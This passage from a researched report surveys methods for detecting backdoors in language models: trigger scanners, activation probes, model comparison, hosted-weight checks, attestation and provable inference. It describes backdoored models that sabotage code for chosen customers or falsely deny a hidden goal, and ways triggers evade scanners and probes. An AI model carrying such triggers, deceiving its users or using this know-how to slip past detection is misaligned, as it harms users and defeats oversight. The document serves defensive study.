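The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's request, then lets it generate text under 510 settings. It then collects strings that recur in the output. To pick out likely triggers, it measures whether a string makes the model largely ignore the rest of the prompt, vary its answers less, and depart from its normal answers. Finally, it adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model misbehaves.

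The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models backdoored to repeat a hostile phrase, and in 5 of 6 backdoored to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but so small a sample is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. The researchers planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, and the other two were already known. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models.

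For insecure code, the scanner counted a string as a trigger if it at least doubled the share of programs in which CodeQL found a vulnerability. CodeQL is poor at recognising missing checks, so the scanner could miss a trigger that removed only the ownership check, even if it tried the right string.

Whether the scanner can recover a trigger also depends on the trigger's type. It can recover fixed strings, such as the contractor's name when it is always spelled the same way. A trigger such as "work for a foreign ministry" can be worded in many ways, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not study such triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, in cases where they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

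An attacker can also make a model's trigger harder to find by training the model to ignore inputs that almost match it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried Microsoft's scanner on their own backdoored model, trained partly on such inputs, and found only weak signs that the model had memorised its training examples.

Other scanners can raise false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an early test on three backdoored models and five clean ones. Its scanner labelled clean models "suspicious" when it had no trusted version of the model for comparison.

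Even a low false alarm rate would matter if people scanned every new model. If one released model in 1,000 had a backdoor (an invented figure), and a scanner caught 88% of backdoors and wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, about 11 of every 12 alarms would be false.

### Probes that monitor a model's internal activity

A probe is a small program trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity. Matsuoka describes earlier work in which simple probes almost perfectly detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, even though the trigger wasn't used to train them.

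In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained more elaborate probes on 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the assistant's final statement contradicted information it had. They tested the probes on coding agents that had been told to carry out a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one. In one set of tests, the best probe scored a randomly chosen harmful step higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions.

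Those figures don't show how many false alarms a user would get. Hollinsworth and colleagues also measured how much the probes caught when set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless steps. At that setting, a contractor whose agents took 10,000 harmless steps a day would get about 100 false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in practice.

One of their experiments closely resembles sabotage that targets only certain customers. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to recommend a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, when its instructions described the user as a business customer, and to deny having this goal. When the instructions included that description, a probe detected 94% of the false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When they described the user as a free customer, the probe detected only 2%, no better than flagging answers at random, so an auditor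 who questioned the model without the business description would have learned almost nothing.

The contractor could avoid this problem by running the probe during its own work, when any trigger based on its identity would be present. But the probes are meant to detect statements that contradict the model's own information. A model that had only learned to write flawed code for certain customers might produce the flawed page without any such contradiction.

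Knowing which internal pattern responds to a trigger doesn't always help to stop the triggered behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some patterns identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, which researchers could suppress by turning off other patterns.

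### Comparing one model with another

Users can look for hidden behaviour by comparing a suspect model's internal activity with that of a second model. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a supposedly clean model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts didn't include the trigger, so the imitator never learned the hidden behaviour. The researchers then gave both models 5,180 other prompts and looked for the topics on which their activity differed most.

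A backdoor activated by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter stood out by 204 standard deviations. A more selective backdoor slanted answers only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. It stood out by about 7 standard deviations, while near misses reached almost 4. Sabotage aimed at one ministry's contractor would probably be closer to the selective backdoor. The method also worked partly because the test prompts included topics close to the triggers, some of which the researchers had specified by hand.

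Feature comparison works on a larger scale. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* collected 100 million matched samples of internal activity from pairs of models reading the same text. A program then sorted the patterns in this activity into those both models shared and those only one had. This is how the researchers found the pattern linked to agreement with the Chinese government in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1.

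The "DeepSeek-R1" in that study was a small version with 8 billion parameters, built on Qwen3, so the two findings aren't independent. The same method found a pattern in Meta's Llama linked to claims of American superiority, and one in an OpenAI model that made it refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. In a test on artificial data, the method found more of the real differences than older versions did, but it usually reported more false ones too.

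Nobody had planted these leanings for the experiment, so the result is more relevant to released models than most backdoor studies. But the leanings affect answers on many common subjects, while a trigger that never appeared in the 100 million samples would leave no activity to compare.

| Test | Where the behaviour came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger recovery (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Planted for research | Found in 41 of 47 models |
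| Probe for the Bird Labs goal (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Planted by the researchers | 94% of false denials caught with the trigger, 2% without |
| Probe for political falsehoods (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | The developers' own training | False answers scored above true ones at least 98% of the time, except in the smallest model |
| Imitation by a clean model (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Mostly planted, plus censorship in Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek | Planted triggers stood out clearly, selective ones less so |
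| Feature comparison (*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*) | The developers' own training | Political leanings found in Chinese and American models |

No published test has found a deliberately planted security backdoor in a major developer's released model. There may be none, or the detection methods may miss them. Researchers can't determine which by testing the methods on backdoors they plant themselves, because these tend to have simpler triggers than a spy agency would choose.

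The people who build such tools are cautious about them. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, announced in December 2026 that it had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely towards more immediate safety work. Anthropic already uses some of the team's tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

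### Checking a hosted copy against the published weights

Many customers use an open-weight model on someone else's servers because the largest models need expensive machines. They depend on the host to run the published weights unaltered. A customer can check this by sending the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then comparing the answers statistically.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford University compared answers from 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models with answers from the published weights. Eleven services differed detectably. The differences may be innocent, since hosts often compress models to save money. But Arbabi and Kerschbaum compared DeepSeek's own service with Amazon's and found that a host can also change politically sensitive answers.

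A trusted copy makes the comparison cheaper. The tester can run it as often as necessary to measure the normal rate of vulnerable programs, and then needs answers only from the service. If p₁ is the known normal rate and p₂ the suspected rate, the number of answers is

n = [1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) + 0.84 × √(p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

for the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of success as before. Detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% then takes about 195 answers from the service, compared with 414 for each of two prompts in the ordinary paired test.

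The contractor must send these requests from its normal account, or it could miss changes made only to that account's answers. Even then, a host that altered one answer in 10,000 would almost certainly pass the check. And if the published weights contain a backdoor, a perfect match confirms only that the host's model has the same backdoor.

Hardware attestation can identify the software behind each answer. A special chip fingerprints the program and model it loads, then signs the result with a key from the chip's manufacturer. The customer's computer checks the signature before it sends any files. Apple uses this approach for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its devices' AI requests. Apple publishes the servers' software in a public log, and its devices send data only to servers that can prove they are running a listed version.

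The customer then has to trust the manufacturer. Intel, AMD and Nvidia make most of the relevant chips and are all American, so attestation would do little to reassure a ministry that feared an American order. Attestation is also weaker against someone with physical access to the machine, which a host under government orders would have. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail that extracted signing keys from protected Intel and AMD systems using equipment costing less than $1,000.

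### What closed providers could offer

Closed providers could prove which model wrote an answer without publishing its weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve. The provider commits to a model by publishing a value that binds it to the model's weights without revealing them. It can then prove cryptographically that this exact model produced a particular response. Anthropic argues that customers need such proofs because judging a model by its output alone is unreliable.

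The main obstacle is the extra computation that proofs require. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times, which is far too much for every request. But if customers demanded proofs for a random 1% of answers, total computation would rise by only about 70–95%. The contractor could instead ask for proofs of the few answers containing code that handles logins, permissions or encryption. It should choose them after receiving the code, so that the provider can't know beforehand which answers it will have to prove.

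A proof that the provider ran the promised model would be useful against targeted sabotage only if it also covered the complete input. Otherwise the provider could run that model with a hidden instruction to leave a check out of the code it writes. The provider would also have to publish its commitments in one place, so that customers in different countries could confirm that they were all using the same model.

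Such a proof still wouldn't show that the model was sound. To help check that, a closed provider could let outside researchers run scanners and probes on the committed weights at its offices. Researchers from several countries would be more convincing than a team whose government might have given the order. They could also check the provider's training procedure for the rigged random numbers that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. One remedy in the 2022 paper is for the customer to supply the random numbers, which would remove the kind of suspicion that surrounds the NSA's point Q.

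### Which claims for openness hold

Holding the weights stops a provider from changing the model unnoticed or giving one customer a different version. It also preserves evidence, because a scanner invented in 2030 will work on a file saved in 2026, whereas outsiders can't scan a hosted model that its provider has deleted. A government that put a backdoor in published weights would therefore risk exposure by any detection method invented later, which makes the sceptics' argument from incentives stronger for open models than for hosted ones.

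Even when many users check a model's open weights, they may all miss the same backdoor. If 1,000 organisations each had an independent 1% chance of finding it, at least one would almost certainly succeed. But they would mostly run the same few scanners, and a trigger tied to one contractor's name might never appear in anyone else's work.

Open weights also don't prove that a model is harmless, since current methods can find some backdoors but can't rule out the rest. The contractor can still reduce the danger, because a model running on the contractor's own machines gets information about the customer only from the text it is given. Before giving the model the files, the contractor could replace identifying details, such as its own name and the ministry's, with neutral ones, then restore them in the finished code. Like the random numbers in the addition example, this would keep the saboteur's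 chosen input from reaching the model. It wouldn't defeat a trigger based on the language of the comments or the subject of the program, so the contractor would still have to review the code.
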